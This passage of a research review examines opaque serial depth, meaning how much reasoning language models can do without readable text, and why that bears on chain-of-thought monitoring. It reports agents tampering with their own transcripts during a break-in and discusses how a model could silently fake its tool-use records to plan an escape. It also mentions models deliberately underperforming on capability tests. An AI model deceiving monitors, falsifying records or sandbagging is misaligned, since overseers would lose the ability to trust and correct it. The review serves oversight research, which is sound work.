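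Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters and used 11 billion per token. Its bound was 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, so they suggest that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

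That comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because their model had 28 layers and Gemma has 48. They also evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of 128,000, but that matters little, since the hand formula for Gemma 3 12B gives a difference of 128 steps. Later figures from the same calculator show the opposite order. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) reports 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. All of these figures are upper bounds, so the true depths could be ordered differently.

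### Redwood Research's version

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also measures the longest unreadable path, but uses different gates and a different test for what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues developed the measure at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems.

Under their test, an output counts as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", meaning that the model learned to produce that kind of output in pre-training, from material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose. The developers must not have added outputs that had no meaning in pre-training, such as vectors or new tokens for private reasoning. They also must not have retrained the model to use familiar tokens as a code for another kind of data, for example by optimizing its text so that a second network can reconstruct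 internal vectors from it.

They also rule out any training method that passes gradients, the signals used to adjust a network's weights, backward through the token into the pass that produced it. Such training would adjust the output in tiny steps that don't correspond to anything in human language. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't pass gradients through tokens, so it doesn't change their status. A developer can therefore calculate the depth from the design and the training plan before training starts.

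A gate in Redwood's version can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. This fixed limit replaces "polynomial in the number of parameters", which, strictly speaking, is meaningful only for a family of ever larger networks.

For a standard transformer with full attention, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

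Suppose a model has 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole model needs 64 × 86 = 5,504. Doubling the context would add 64 steps, doubling the width would add 256, and adding one layer would add 86.

This 5,504 is not directly comparable with the Gemma figures in the table, because Redwood's gates do more per step. A direct comparison would make the 64-layer model seem shallower than Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU takes three steps under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues but only one under Redwood's. Two 16-bit numbers also fit into one 32-bit value, so a gate at the bottom of a sum can take in four numbers instead of two. Redwood's calculation also runs much of the normalization in parallel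 with other work. By this accounting, a short-range layer of Gemma 3 1B takes 73 steps instead of 169, and the whole model takes 1,954 instead of 4,490. The approximation gives about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, slightly less than for the 64-layer model, which fits its 62 layers.

For this reason, Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

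In Redwood's survey of open models that write a chain of thought, none has a depth above 17,000. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in the survey closely follows the number of layers, and has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. Redwood estimates that depth will double only every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year.

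### Who decides what is readable

The choice of readable points can matter more than everything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of tokens at once and then revises the block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, plus one vector per position that blends the embeddings of the likeliest tokens. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 if these vectors are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the vectors are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that figure. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the larger number overstates typical use about threefold.)

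Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry anything beyond a few tokens. The model did as well as before on benchmarks in coding, mathematics and science when they limited each vector to its eight most probable tokens, and also when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. The tokens kept by the probability cut-off were mostly guesses at the final text at or near the same position, but the eight-token version included many tokens with no clear meaning.

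Redwood still classifies DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth, because pre-training did not clearly tie these vectors to anything people can read. It also doubts that methods for decoding vectors will keep up as models grow. The two groups also disagree about models that feed back a mixture of several tokens instead of a single one, because only Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable. The evidence for DiffusionGemma is good, but it applies to one model with one training history. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read. A developer who relied on such tests would have to repeat them for every new model, and could run them only after training it.

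Redwood's rule has the opposite weakness, because it still counts the text as readable if training gradually turns it into gibberish. A model that drifted into something like the disguised Catalan numbers during ordinary reinforcement learning would keep its low depth, although nobody could follow its reasoning. Redwood accepts this because requiring clean English would give developers a reason to train the text to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. With that requirement, developers also couldn't know a model's depth in advance.

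Legibility needs to be measured separately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a language model grade each chain of thought for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such checks as a minimum and suggest a harder test, in which the written steps are replaced with paraphrases. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on something in the wording that people don't see, although the unfamiliar phrasing could also explain some of the drop.

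Readable text can show intermediate values without the reasons for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its guess, but not why. An ordinary chain of thought often includes the reason because it imitates people explaining themselves. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure whether the text includes reasons.

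### Depth is not ability

The count is an upper limit, and a model may use far fewer steps. Training can also increase how much reasoning a model does without writing it out, even if its depth stays the same. Redwood cites work by Deng and others, who trained models to do several previously written steps in a single forward pass, with no change to the architecture.

In September 2026, after a press report that OpenAI's model Astra runs its layers in a loop, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Yet the essay *astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier models, and has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Redwood considers the cause unclear. If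 the models just before Astra were shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were, and that could partly explain the difference.

Redwood responds that developers should also measure what a model can do without a chain of thought. But researchers have no standard way to do that. In such a test, a model may perform below its ability, perhaps deliberately, and fine-tuning it to bring out its full ability may also teach it new skills. These tests also come too late to inform the decision about which model to train.

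Trivial operations can also inflate the count. Each of the 61 layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalization routines of 100 steps each, which adds 12,200 steps in total. A routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition and says a company could justify leaving such steps out by disclosing how little arithmetic they involve. It finds Kimi-K3 harder to judge. That model's extra depth comes from a form of attention that updates a running state, which Redwood considers somewhat worrying, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

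### How low a bound would have to be

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that bounds of this size offer much protection. In a comment quoted in the post on Astra's architecture, he says he asked experts on circuit complexity about the argument, and they agree so far that a depth bound helps only if it is very low. He calls a bound in the hundreds "fake". The post interprets this as hundreds of layers, because existing models already exceed a hundred serial operations, and describes his general point as plausible.

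The pointer task supports him. A prompt of 131,072 tokens can hold a chain of at most 131,072 pointers, which the construction by Sanford and colleagues would follow in 19 layers. The 64-layer model in the worked example would have 45 layers to spare, if training ever found such a solution. On the other side, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a result that, under common conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve certain planning problems in which actions have partly random outcomes. But this result also concerns ever larger problems, and it doesn't identify a plan that would take more than 5,504 steps to work out.

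Proposed thresholds also depend on what counts as a serial step. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, once suggested that a model still reasons mainly in text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. He estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, roughly four per layer, so his limit would allow 250 passes in a row without readable text. Redwood's approximation gives 84 steps per layer for GPT-3, which would make those 250 passes about two million steps.

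We also don't know how many hidden steps a model would need to get around its overseers. The estimate in the post on Astra was lowered after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and tampered with their own transcripts. A model might only have to work out silently how to fake the records of its tool use, because it could then plan the rest of the escape in the faked records. The post's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to devise a robust scheme of this kind, but that ten or twenty times might be.

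Irving's objection applies most strongly to treating a bound as a guarantee that a model must write its plans down. It matters less for comparing designs, which is Redwood's main purpose. If the 64-layer model fed its last hidden vector back in for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, its depth would rise from 5,504 to about 5.5 million, and neither the choice of gates nor a few wasteful normalizations could explain an increase that large.

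## Experiments with small models trained for the purpose

A bound on serial depth doesn't show how much of that depth a trained model uses. To find out, researchers train small transformers from random weights on tasks they invent. They know all of the model's training data, and they can change the number of layers, the width, the data or the number of tokens while holding the rest fixed.

Published models don't let researchers isolate the effect of depth on reasoning. Most of their training text comes from the internet, so what looks like reasoning may be recall of a nearly identical problem in that text. Two published models that differ in depth usually differ in many other ways too.

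### Why written solutions still need layers

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on school math problems with written solutions. They generated the problems with a program because GSM8K, a standard benchmark, has only about 7,500 training problems. Each problem describes how some quantities depend on others, with the sentences in random order. The numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

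The solutions in the training data perform one operation at a time and include only the operations needed for the answer. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The solution computes X and then Y, and omits E.

Ye and colleagues trained two models at each of five depths, one with about twice as many parameters as the other. They made the deeper models narrower to keep the parameter counts for each size about equal across depths. The table gives the average accuracy over all the test sets, many of which contain longer problems than any in the training data.

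| Layers | Smaller model: width | Smaller model: accuracy | Larger model: width | Larger model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

The 20-layer model of width 576 beat the 4-layer model of width 1,920, which has about twice as many parameters. The gap was widest on the longest problems. On problems with 32 operations where the question came last, the 20-layer model solved 87.4% and the 4-layer model 27.3%, after training on problems with at most 21 operations. But most of the improvement came between four and eight layers, so the experiment is better evidence that four layers are too few than that every extra layer helps.

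Ye and colleagues argue that these models need the layers for planning. The models write out all their arithmetic, so they don't need the layers for a long calculation. But to leave out E, a model has to work out which quantities the answer depends on, and it doesn't do this in the written solution.

To look for the plan, the researchers froze the network and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on its top layer at the end of the question. The probe judged, for any named quantity, whether the answer depends on it. On the longest problems of the kind seen in training, it was right at least 99.6% of the time. The same probe did much worse on an untrained network, so the information came from the model's training, not the probe's.

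In a 20-layer model, the lower layers were good at identifying necessary quantities close to the question, and the higher layers could also identify those up to eight links away. The model therefore seems to trace the dependencies backward through its layers before it writes anything.

The models' mistakes suggest that the plan found by the probe plays a part in the answer, which the probe alone could not show. Ye and colleagues collected cases where a model reached the right answer but included a needless step. The probe correctly classified the quantities in those steps as unnecessary only 17% to 49% of the time. In most of these cases, then, the network had already marked the quantity as necessary before it wrote the first line.

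Ye and colleagues add two qualifications. If the training solutions spelled out the backward search ("Y needs X, so find X first"), a model could do that search in text and would need fewer layers. Also, a single layer might handle more than one link, so eight links don't necessarily require eight layers.

These solutions contain correct arithmetic in a sensible order, but a reader can't see the computation that determined the order, which happens in the layers at token positions before the solution begins.

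### Facts the upper layers can't reach

In the mathematics problems, everything the model needs is in the prompt. A model can also combine facts it learned in training and stores in its weights. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", it has to look up his wife, Michelle, and then her year of birth. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the person who connects them, here Michelle, the bridge.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) taught an 8-layer transformer 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They also trained it on many two-hop questions and answers built from only 95% of these facts. The model saw the other 2,000 facts only individually.

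After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorized over 99% of its training examples but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly, even when these used facts it had seen in other combinations. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations of those facts rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement called grokking. On questions built from the 2,000 set-aside facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

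To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues examined the internal states with activation patching and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state to see which token it most resembles. In the trained model, the lower five layers look up the bridge and store it at the position of the first relation ("wife"). Through those layers, the position of the second relation ("born in") still represents that relation. The upper three layers use both to look up the final answer.

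The second lookup therefore happens in higher layers than the first, with different weights. It can't use a fact stored only in the lower layers, so the network has to store a second copy higher up. Training creates that copy only for facts that appear as the second hop of some training question, and the set-aside facts never do. On questions about them, the model still had the correct bridge in layer 5 but could not complete the second lookup.

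The path rule means that the bridge can get from layer 5 back to the lower layers only if the model writes it down. Once the model has written "Michelle", it can look up her birth year with the same weights it uses for any one-hop question. Writing the bridge therefore helps even a network with plenty of layers for both hops, because the network doesn't have to store facts twice.

A second task supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. The comparison also requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once. On this task, the models did generalize to set-aside facts.

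Wang and colleagues also tried making layers 5 to 8 share the weights of layers 1 to 4, so that both hops could use every fact. This model did learn to answer two-hop questions about the set-aside facts, though much later than it learned to answer those about the other facts.

Sharing weights was only a partial remedy. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained shared-weight models on the same kind of data and then taught them 2,000 new facts. When a new fact came first in a question, the models could often find the bridge and go on to the answer. When a new fact came second, they found the bridge but not the answer. Since both hops used the same weights, a missing copy of the fact in the upper layers can't fully explain this failure. A network may also have to learn to look up facts from a bridge it has computed, because the vector for that bridge may differ from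 the one it gets when it reads the name.

He and colleagues also found that models can reach the right answers by different routes. They gave one model extra two-hop questions with the set-aside facts in both positions, and it learned to answer through the bridge within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million without the extra questions. Another model got extra questions with those facts only in the second position. It too became accurate on the set-aside facts, so you couldn't tell from test scores alone which model had learned to chain lookups. But the logit lens no longer found the correct bridge in the second model's middle layers, and when He and colleagues taught this model new facts, it memorized them but couldn't combine them.

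*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the training questions. Separate training on single facts sped up learning but wasn't necessary. However, models succeeded on the second hop only if the training questions included particular combinations of facts.

Sharing weights between layers lowers accuracy on other tasks. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) compares designs that run the same number of layer passes per token. On addition, a model with separate weights in each layer got 80% of the characters right, and a model that looped through one layer got 66%. The looped model had far fewer parameters, because the comparison matched computation and not size. A third design, which refined an internal draft in nested loops, got only 12%. It did no better at copying its input, so it probably failed to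 train properly, and its score is weak evidence of what such a design could compute.

### More hops, much more data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the task to three and four hops. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, on facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations. The model had to answer questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing out intermediate steps. They increased the number of training questions until accuracy on new questions passed 80%.

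| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

Each extra hop multiplied the required data by ten because there were more ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, although every question still needed four facts.

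Teaching the hops in order of difficulty considerably reduced the amount of training data needed, but that amount still grew with each hop. Simply mixing easier questions into the training data helped only a little.

Inside the four-hop model, Yao and colleagues found representations of the intermediate people one after another, from the lower layers to the higher. The number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and Yao and colleagues proved a lower bound suggesting that this growth may be unavoidable.

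The number of hops that fit into a stack of layers depends on where the facts are, so this result is consistent with the pointer example, where three rounds of doubling are enough for eight hops. In that example, every entry has its own position in the prompt, and the lookups for all the entries can happen at the same time. In Yao and colleagues' task, the facts are in the weights. The instructor's teacher has no position in the text, so the network can't begin to look up anything about that person until it has identified them.

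When the whole problem is in the prompt, a model can learn the parallel method through training. In 2025, Li, Guo and Andreas trained models to track the order of objects through a series of swaps, as in the cup problem. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs, much as in the theoretical constructions. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used pairwise combination to find the correct order among the rest. Models that used the second method tended to learn more slowly and generalize less well.

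Models also learn shortcuts in arithmetic. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch to solve multi-step problems without writing the steps. When all the training problems followed one fixed pattern, the model worked through the steps internally and did well, even on problems unlike those in its training data. When the training problems varied in pattern, it overfitted to one pattern and failed on others.

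Ye and colleagues shuffled the sentences in every problem, and their models could still solve the problems. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that their models worked out only the plan within their layers and wrote out the arithmetic. The model then reads each written result as an ordinary token, in the same form however the problem was phrased.

### What extra tokens do in training

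The simplest use of a written step is to carry a running result. In 2024, Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to write out intermediate results on tasks such as telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s. The models developed attention heads that the researchers called iteration heads. At each step, attention fetches the next input item, and the network combines it with the result in the last written token. Training thus produced a version of the loop that the theorists built by hand.

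Tokens can also serve as memory when the model can't look back far enough. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, invented languages in which each text is the bottom row of a tree. In one, every node has a different colour from its parent, and the text lists the colours of the bottom row. Nodes far apart in the text may share an ancestor near the top of the tree, so a model has to keep the colours consistent over long distances.

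A tree with four branches per node, six levels and three colours produces a text of 4,096 tokens. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that, if the tree has enough branches for the number of colours, a model that can use only a limited stretch of recent text will almost always produce a sequence that no tree could have generated. To avoid this, the model's window has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. But a model that can write and update notes about its position in the tree needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the length. Transformers they trained on the language matched both predictions.

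The notes in this experiment keep information that the model could otherwise no longer attend to, but they don't save any serial steps. A transformer that can attend to its whole text could use its cache for the same purpose without writing notes, so the need for them depends on how far back a model can attend.

In other experiments, the extra tokens have no content. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman gave small transformers a row of dots to process before answering. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A network can check many combinations in parallel. The models learned to solve this task with the dots, but not when they had to answer immediately.

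The models learned to use the dots only when the training data also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions didn't help, presumably because each step depends on the one before.

Goyal and colleagues had tried a similar idea on ordinary text in 2023. They added a special pause token to the training data of a model with a billion parameters, and delayed its answers until it had processed several of these tokens. The model improved on eight of nine tasks, by 18 points on a set of reading questions but by only one point on GSM8K. The gains appeared when pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A model pretrained without pauses is unlikely to have learned to use the extra positions.

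In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber started from full written solutions instead. They trained models on multiplication with every intermediate step in the text, then deleted the steps a few at a time and continued training after each deletion, until only the answer was left. The smallest GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. With standard training on questions and answers, it couldn't get beyond four digits.

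A model that fails at a task without written steps may still be able to learn to do it without them. For nine-digit multiplication, the layers had room for the work, but ordinary training didn't find the method. Gradual deletion is a deliberate procedure, so we can't tell from this experiment how often work moves from written steps into the layers by accident.

### Preparing for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) consider two explanations for why the keys and values stored at one position are useful at later ones. The network might compute some features only because they help at later positions, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help predict the next token might also happen to help later, which they call breadcrumbs.

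If the internal state at a position contains only breadcrumbs, an investigator can try to explain all of it by how it helps predict the next token. But if the model is pre-caching, some of the computation there can be explained only by a later token, which may be hundreds of positions away.

Wu and colleagues tested this by changing how the model learns. During training, the prediction error at each position produces a gradient. The error at position j depends on the computation at j, but also on the earlier positions that j read through attention. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as position i uses them, the full gradient is

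∇ℓ = Σⱼ Σᵢ≤ⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Only the terms in which i is smaller than j train the model to compute information at one position for use at a later one. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and kept those in which i equals j. Under this "myopic" training, later positions can still use what earlier positions computed, but the earlier computation isn't optimized for that use. The myopia gap, the difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching reduces error.

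The method was checked on a task built to reward pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the model must repeat x. If it is on, the model must add up the values of sin(10x) from the previous ten positions. A small two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but each position can compute its own in the first layer, and the second layer can add them up.

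Ordinary training found this solution, and a linear probe could read each position's sine after the first layer. Training found it even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gave any given sine about a 90% chance of never being used. At that 1% setting, the ordinary model's error was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, close to the 1.26 for always answering zero.

The gap was small on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens and measured its average prediction error.

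| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduces the error by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without any pre-caching. The small gap doesn't prove that the ordinary model avoids pre-caching, since it might pre-cache even if it could do nearly as well without it. Another model was therefore trained to read the ordinary model's stored states but make only its own next-token predictions. Its error was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The improvement should have been larger if the ordinary model were giving up much accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

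For larger models, Wu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap grew with size. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because they fine-tuned pretrained models instead of training from scratch, so part of the gap may reflect how much myopic training disrupts what a larger model has already learned. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation. And because the gap is an average over all tokens, it can hide pre-caching that matters a great deal on a few of them.

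In the mathematics experiment by Ye and colleagues, the models had computed which quantities depended on which by the end of the problem description, before the question appeared. They did this even for quantities that turned out not to matter. This information helps little with predicting the next word but is very useful for the solution, so it looks like pre-caching, although nobody has applied the gradient test to it.

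The same test helps to explain filler tokens. Wu and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to five digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order and padded each number with zeros, so 73 became "3 7 0 0 0". These zeros are easy to predict, so the model has spare capacity at their positions. When numbers were padded to ten places instead of five, the ordinary model improved, getting 99% of the five-digit products right, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. The network uses filler positions for multiplication only if training rewards computation there for its effect on later tokens.

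Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since all their computation is used to predict the next token. The evidence so far suggests that training a small model to be myopic would make it slightly worse on ordinary text and much worse at multiplication.

### From small models to large ones

Successes in small models generalize to larger models more safely than failures do. If a 12-layer model can learn to chain four lookups, a much deeper model that fails to chain two probably doesn't fail for lack of layers. A small model's failure could come from its size, its data or too little training, and in these experiments the cause was often one of the last two.

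The data are also more controlled than the text large models learn from. Wang and colleagues excluded 2,000 facts from every two-hop question, but internet text has no such separation. A famous person's birth year may appear in thousands of contexts, some of which use it as a second hop, while an obscure person's may appear only once. If Wang and colleagues' explanation holds for large models, the models' ability to combine facts should vary from fact to fact, and a single average score would describe it poorly.

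Larger versions of these models don't always behave like smaller ones. Wang and colleagues found that their larger models learned in fewer steps but still failed on the set-aside facts. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching increased with model size. None of these small models went through the long reinforcement learning that teaches current models to reason in text, which could shift computation between layers and generated tokens in either direction.

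Another advantage of small models is that the researcher who invents the task knows which intermediate result each answer depends on. If answering a question requires first identifying Michelle, the researcher can search every layer for her name. A large model answering an ordinary question may use an intermediate result that nobody has thought to look for.

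## How much large models can work out before writing anything

Researchers can test how much a large model works out in its layers even if they don't know which intermediate results to look for. They ask a question that would take a person several steps, make the model answer immediately, and check the answer. If the model is right more often than memory or guessing would explain, it must have done some of the work before writing its first token.

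### Making a model answer immediately

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used this design on mathematics problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He told the models to reply with only a number and included ten solved examples to show the format. With Anthropic's Claude models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

Many newer models reason by default, in text that the provider doesn't show to the user. The provider does report how many reasoning tokens each reply used, so researchers can check that the count is zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt gave it 20 solved examples to discourage reasoning, cut replies off at 20 tokens, and counted a reply as wrong if it came with any reasoning. The service that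 relayed his requests might still have left out some of the reasoning. He put the chance that this seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%, partly because the model still failed at the hardest questions.

A model may also remember the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% on well-known sets of competition problems without reasoning, and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that works out its answers should do worse as the problems get harder, so Greenblatt concluded that Opus 4.5 had probably memorized many of the answers. He then collected 907 mostly easy problems from less widely circulated sources, mainly US middle-school competitions and Hungarian high-school ones. Accuracy on these problems fell smoothly as difficulty increased. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them without reasoning and 91% when it could reason first.

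### From accuracy to minutes

Accuracy depends on how hard the questions happen to be, so researchers often convert it into a time horizon. The time horizon without chain of thought is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model that answers immediately succeeds half the time. Researchers find it by fitting a curve like this one:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is one half.

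Greenblatt got the human times by having Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students. When the prompt contained five copies of the problem, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those in the 3–4 minute range, so its horizon on this set was about 3–4 minutes. In that range, it correctly worked out how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, but gave the wrong answer for how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11.

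Gould and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of task in *Think Fast* (June 2026). Their suite has 31 benchmarks with short answers, including school exams, chess puzzles and logic problems, and six with longer outputs, such as programs. The short answers are the cleaner test because the earlier tokens of a longer output can carry intermediate results. The team's follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, explains that every benchmark gets equal weight and that the scores are adjusted for lucky guesses. The team also repeats the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the benchmarks and questions to see how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

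The horizon depends heavily on that choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The team's median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected them to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### Why Astra has no firm time horizon

In September 2026, the team ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four.

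These high scores make the fit less reliable, because it needs tasks on which the model starts to fail. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the best-fitting curve had a horizon of 2.5 hours and a k of only 0.276. The point where such a flat curve crosses 50% is very uncertain. The curve also implies that Astra succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one minute and would immediately solve 35% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. The second figure is hard to believe.

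The team therefore added hypothetical benchmarks made of long tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. In the main version there are ten, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, to balance the ten on which Astra scored nearly 100%. This reduces the best fit from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes. The medians over the resampled fits show how much depends on the number of invented benchmarks:

| Benchmarks in the fit | Median horizon | 95% interval |
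|---|---|---|
| 31 real ones | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks |
| The same, plus one hypothetical (2 hours) | 1.1 hours | 9.3 minutes to 219 hours |
| The same, plus three (4, 8 and 16 hours) | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| The same, plus ten (2 to 96 hours) | 23 minutes | 8.2 minutes to 1.0 hour |

The team roughly estimates that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably around 15–40 minutes. It notes that the UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

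In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader asked what evidence supports the zeros. The team replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it seems reasonable to assume that there are a few benchmarks of very long tasks it would fail. A commenter agreed that such benchmarks probably exist, but objected to assuming that Astra would score zero on every task of two hours or more. Given the existing data, the commenter would not be surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. This seems right, because the lower end of the short-answer interval stays between 6 and 14 minutes in every version of the fit, while the upper end comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros.

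Astra's range also lies inside GPT-5.5's interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes, so the horizons alone are weak evidence that Astra improved on GPT-5.5. The accuracy scores are much better evidence because they compare the models on the same 37 benchmarks. Astra did at least as well on 33 of them, and its average gain was 19.5 percentage points. On a task that requires following a chain of lookups, accuracy rose from 63% to 100%. The team gave Astra a different prompt, with an instruction to answer from immediate recall, and took one answer per question instead of eight. But a change of prompt is unlikely to explain gains this large on so many tasks.

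### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, let researchers vary how much parallel work a model can do without changing its number of layers. In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well on common benchmarks with and without filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites these results from 2023 studies.

Greenblatt repeated the test on newer models. After each competition problem, he added either the numbers from 1 to 300 or four more copies of the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

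| Model | Problem once | With numbers to 300 | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |

Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain, so the ability went unnoticed for well over a year. Nobody seems to have trained these models to use filler, unlike the small models in the experiments with dots and pauses. The gain is modest, since Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem makes a capable model's time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

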